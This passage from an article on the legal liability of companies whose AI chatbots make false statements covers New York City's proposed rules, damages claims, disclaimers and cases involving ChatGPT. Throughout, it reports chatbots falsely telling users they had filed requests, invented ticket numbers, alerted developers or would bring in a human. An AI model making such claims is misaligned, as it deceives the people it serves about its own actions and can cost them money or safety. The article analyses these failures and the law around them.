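New York's proposal comes closer to covering the false statement itself. As Brinsa describes it, the proposal would make it a deceptive and unconscionable practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. "I've submitted your request" is erroneous if no request exists. Because the proposal requires repetition, one invented ticket number might not be enough, but days of false assurances like those Fisk Bennett received probably would be.

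A company that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the New York rule, though it could try to prove otherwise. That presumption would help when the assistant has nobody to escalate to. It would help less when an assistant offers a callback, which the rule accepts as an alternative, and then never books it, because the city would have to treat that callback as no way to reach a person.

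Both sets of penalties are small for large companies unless regulators count many violations, and the fines don't compensate the customer. The city administration has also proposed the POWER Act, which would let consumers seek relief directly from businesses, according to Newsroom America. The city has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, partly over an allegedly misleading AI chatbot, according to the same announcement. That case may show how far existing consumer law reaches before the new rule takes effect.

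### When a general chatbot claims to have contacted its maker

Suppose a user of a general chatbot loses some notes, complains in the chat, and gets the reply "I've alerted the developers." Like the statement about the coffee machine, this is false, but a claim for damages would probably fail.

The user would first have to show what they would otherwise have done, such as sending a report form. Then they would have to show that the form would have helped them, and reporting a fault rarely brings back lost notes. The coffee-machine customer, by contrast, had a right to $400 that depended on a message arriving by a certain date.

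It is also less clear that the chatbot speaks for its maker on support matters. OpenAI and Anthropic provide separate help pages and support bots, so they could argue that users should not treat the main chat window as a place to complain. That argument is weaker in Allan Brooks's case, because ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it could report the conversation. Even Steven Adler had to ask OpenAI whether that was true, so it seems harsh to call Brooks's reliance unreasonable.

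His financial loss from the false statements would still be hard to identify, because he also contacted OpenAI's real support address and most of the harm he alleges came from the weeks before he tried to report anything. Consumer-protection law suits such a claim better than negligence does, because a regulator has to prove only that the statement was likely to affect what people did, not what one user lost.

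In Zane Shamblin's case, the loss is clear. His parents' lawsuit rests on much more than ChatGPT's promise to bring in a human, and they don't need to prove that this promise alone caused his death. If the promise were considered on its own, the dispute would be over whether he believed it on his last night, after ChatGPT had told him weeks earlier that it couldn't bring anyone in.

### What a disclaimer can do

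Many assistants display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". This gives users a reason to check facts, but it is inadequate when the assistant invents a ticket number. The customer can't check the ticket system or learn from the warning that the assistant is unable to submit refund requests. Under the FTC's approach, small print generally can't make up for a clear claim that misleads people. In the EU, the UPC judgment makes it difficult for a company to blame a customer for not checking.

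In Moffatt, Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't decide whether they would have. Low, another legal academic in the mailing-list discussion, wondered whether such a term would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. Hinojosa thinks boilerplate disclaimers shouldn't protect companies, because if they did, companies could replace staff with unreliable chatbots and pass the cost of errors to customers.

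Disclaimers give companies more legal protection when the product is a general chatbot. In the Georgia case, the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist to whom ChatGPT made the false accusation knew this and soon established that the story was untrue. He could check it against a court document, whereas a user told that a safety team is reviewing their chat has nothing to check the claim against.

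A specific warning at the right moment is more likely to protect a company. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers of their AI tools' limitations. If the shop had written above the chat box, "This assistant can't submit refund requests. Please use the form by 30 June", the customer would find it much harder to show that she reasonably relied on the assistant. But she could still point out that the assistant then gave her a ticket number, and a court might give that direct answer more weight than a general notice.

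Telling customers that they are talking to a machine is a separate duty. Under New York City's proposed rules, failing to say so at the start would itself be a deceptive practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. This disclosure wouldn't excuse a false ticket number, since a customer who knows she is talking to software can still expect it to have filed her request.
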